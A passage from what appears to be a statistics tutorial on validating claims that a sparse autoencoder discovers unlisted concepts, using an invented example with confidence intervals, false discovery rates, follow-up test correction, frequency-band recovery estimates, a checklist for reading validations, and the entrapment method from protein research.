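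$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

This gives 63 to 84%, so the choice of interval hardly matters here. It matters more near 0 or 100%. If all 60 candidates had held up, the Wald interval would have run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would have started at 94%.

The sample has to be random. Leek, Taub and Rasgon (2012), in *A statistical approach to selecting and confirming validation targets in -omics experiments*, examined 591 genes that differed between two kinds of tissue at a false discovery rate of 10%. The 20 most significant genes all passed an independent test, but random samples of 20 contained 1.65 false ones on average. In another study, researchers reported 388 gene segments with a false discovery rate below 1%, then tested 31 of them and confirmed 28. Leek and colleagues calculate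 that the actual false discovery rate was probably between 4% and 25%.

The plan starts with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 on the false discovery share. After 15 failures in 60 tests, the share has a Beta(16, 46) distribution, with only about a 0.2% chance of being 12% or less. The null control had implied that 88% of candidates would hold up, a false discovery share of 12%, so it was too lenient for unlisted candidates.

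Part of the gap comes from using one error rate for all 2,000 candidates. The same problem arises in searches for new peptides among known ones, where *Prospects and challenges of cancer systems medicine* explains that a shared rate understates the errors among the new peptides. *Discovery of coding regions in the human genome* describes the remedy, which is to discard the known peptides and divide the remaining decoy matches by the remaining real ones. In our invented example, 210 of the 240 null candidates match no labelled concept, so the estimated error rate for unlisted candidates is 210/1,400, or 15%. That still implies 85% should hold up. Near misses could explain the rest of the gap, although 85% is close enough to the edge of the interval that chance may have contributed.

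The null control is still useful because the validator can easily rerun it whenever the team changes its filters. But stricter filters may remove chance matches faster than near misses, so the validator should draw a new follow-up sample before trusting a lower estimate.

### Checking the follow-up test

A follow-up test can also be wrong. Let $s$ be the share of real candidates that pass it and $f$ the share of false ones that pass. If a share $q$ of the sample passes, the share that is real is:

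$$t = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

If the test passed 90% of real candidates and 5% of false ones, correcting for those errors would raise the 75% to 82%, with an interval of about 68 to 93%. The validator could then no longer say the null control was too lenient. To measure the error rates, the validator mixes 100 extra candidates into the sample without telling whoever runs the test. Fifty are recovered planted features described by their true rules, and 49 pass. The other 50 have descriptions that belong to different latents, and one passes. The corrected share is (0.75 − 0.02)/(0.98 − 0.02), or 76%, so the original result holds.

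*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on real SAEs for small language models. The researchers accepted a latent as representing a word if the word was more than four times as common as usual where the latent was active. This test rejected all 16 null latents. They then removed each accepted latent's contribution and checked whether the model got worse at predicting that word in particular. Removal had this effect for 45% of 405 accepted latents, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were about equally active.

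Some of the missing 55% were failures of the follow-up test rather than the SAEs. The researchers also removed directions that they had calculated should affect the word. In the two setups with the larger model, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so the test was unreliable there. In the two with the smaller model, the test detected 90% of such directions but only 40% of the accepted latents. When the researchers instead activated latents where they were normally inactive, 65% had the expected effect, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

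The validator can do without such interventions, because the team does not claim that the model uses these concepts in its computations.

### Estimating the mix from confirmed candidates

The follow-up sample also gives some evidence about the mix of unlisted concepts. If 75% of the 1,400 candidates are real, the SAE has found about 1,050 unlisted concepts. The validator sorts the 45 confirmed candidates by frequency, scales them up to 1,050, and divides each number by that band's recovery rate:

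| Band | Confirmed in sample | Estimated number found | Recovery rate | Estimated number in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 18 | 420 | 85% | 494 |
| Medium | 21 | 490 | 50% | 980 |
| Rare | 6 | 140 | 6% | 2,333 |
| All | 45 | 1,050 | 28% | 3,807 |

The estimated mix is 13% common, 26% medium and 61% rare, which is close to what the validator had assumed. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are less likely than others to be sampled, weighting each person by one divided by their chance of being sampled.

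The estimate is fragile because it depends heavily on the rare band. Six successes in 100 planted features give a Wilson interval of about 3 to 12% for that band's recovery rate. Over that interval, the overall recovery rate ranges from 16% to 40%, which is below half throughout. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from having only six rare candidates in the follow-up sample. The method also counts a concept twice if two latents represent it.

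### The verdict

The validator can report that most of the unlisted candidates are real, since 75% held up on new texts (interval 63 to 84%). The evidence does not support the claim that the SAE finds most unlisted concepts. The SAE finds most of the common features of the planted kind but very few of the rare ones, and the best available estimate of its overall recovery is between a quarter and a third. The claim could be true only if common unlisted concepts outnumber rare ones, and the confirmed candidates suggest the opposite.

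The verdict should also list the kinds of feature that were not planted. Every planted feature was a single direction, and none implied another. The validator therefore has no recovery rate for concepts that lie on a curve, like the days of the week, or for features prone to absorption. If a fifth of unlisted concepts were of kinds the SAE cannot find, the 27% estimate would fall to 22%.

The validator should also keep the 15 candidates that failed the follow-up on a separate list and not call them false, since some may be unconceived concepts with poor descriptions.

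### A checklist for reading someone else's validation

| What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| A claim about a stated population, with a number that could prove it wrong | "Finds unknown concepts", with no share or threshold |
| Recovery rates for separate frequency bands | One average score over a labelled list |
| Results for several assumed mixes | A score on labelled concepts quoted as if it applied to unlisted ones |
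| Test features that played no part in tuning the tool | The developers chose the features, or chose settings after seeing the scores |
| A null control that goes through every filter | The paper gives only the real tool's score |
| A separate false discovery share for unlisted candidates | One rate covers familiar and new candidates together |
| A random follow-up sample | The paper shows "top" or "selected" examples |
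| Known true and false cases in the follow-up | A pass rate with nothing to compare it with |
| Counts and intervals | Percentages without the numbers behind them |
| A list of the kinds of feature that nobody tested | The limitations mention only the size of the sample |

A paper can include a null control and still misread it. One common method is to hide known-false entries in a tool's input and count how many it reports, which protein researchers call entrapment. Suppose the input contains equal numbers of known-false and ordinary entries, and the tool reports 240 of the known-false ones and 2,000 of the others. The 240 make up 11% of the output, but that is only a lower bound, because some of the ordinary entries are false too. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, give a formula that also allows for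 those. With $N_E$ known-false and $N_T$ ordinary entries in the output, and $r$ known-false entries in the input for every ordinary one, the estimated share of false entries in the whole output is:

$$\frac{N_E\,(1 + 1/r)}{N_T + N_E}$$

In this example, the formula gives 480/2,240, or 21%. On average it overestimates the true share, so a low result is evidence that a tool keeps its errors under control. Wen and colleagues surveyed 17 published analyses and found that only three used a valid method. Some of the others presented the lower bound as evidence that errors were under control. They also tested three popular tools for one type of protein measurement, and none consistently kept its errors at the rate it reported. A tool that understates its error rate has an unfair advantage in comparisons, because it reports more discoveries at the same stated error rate than a tool with an accurate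 estimate.
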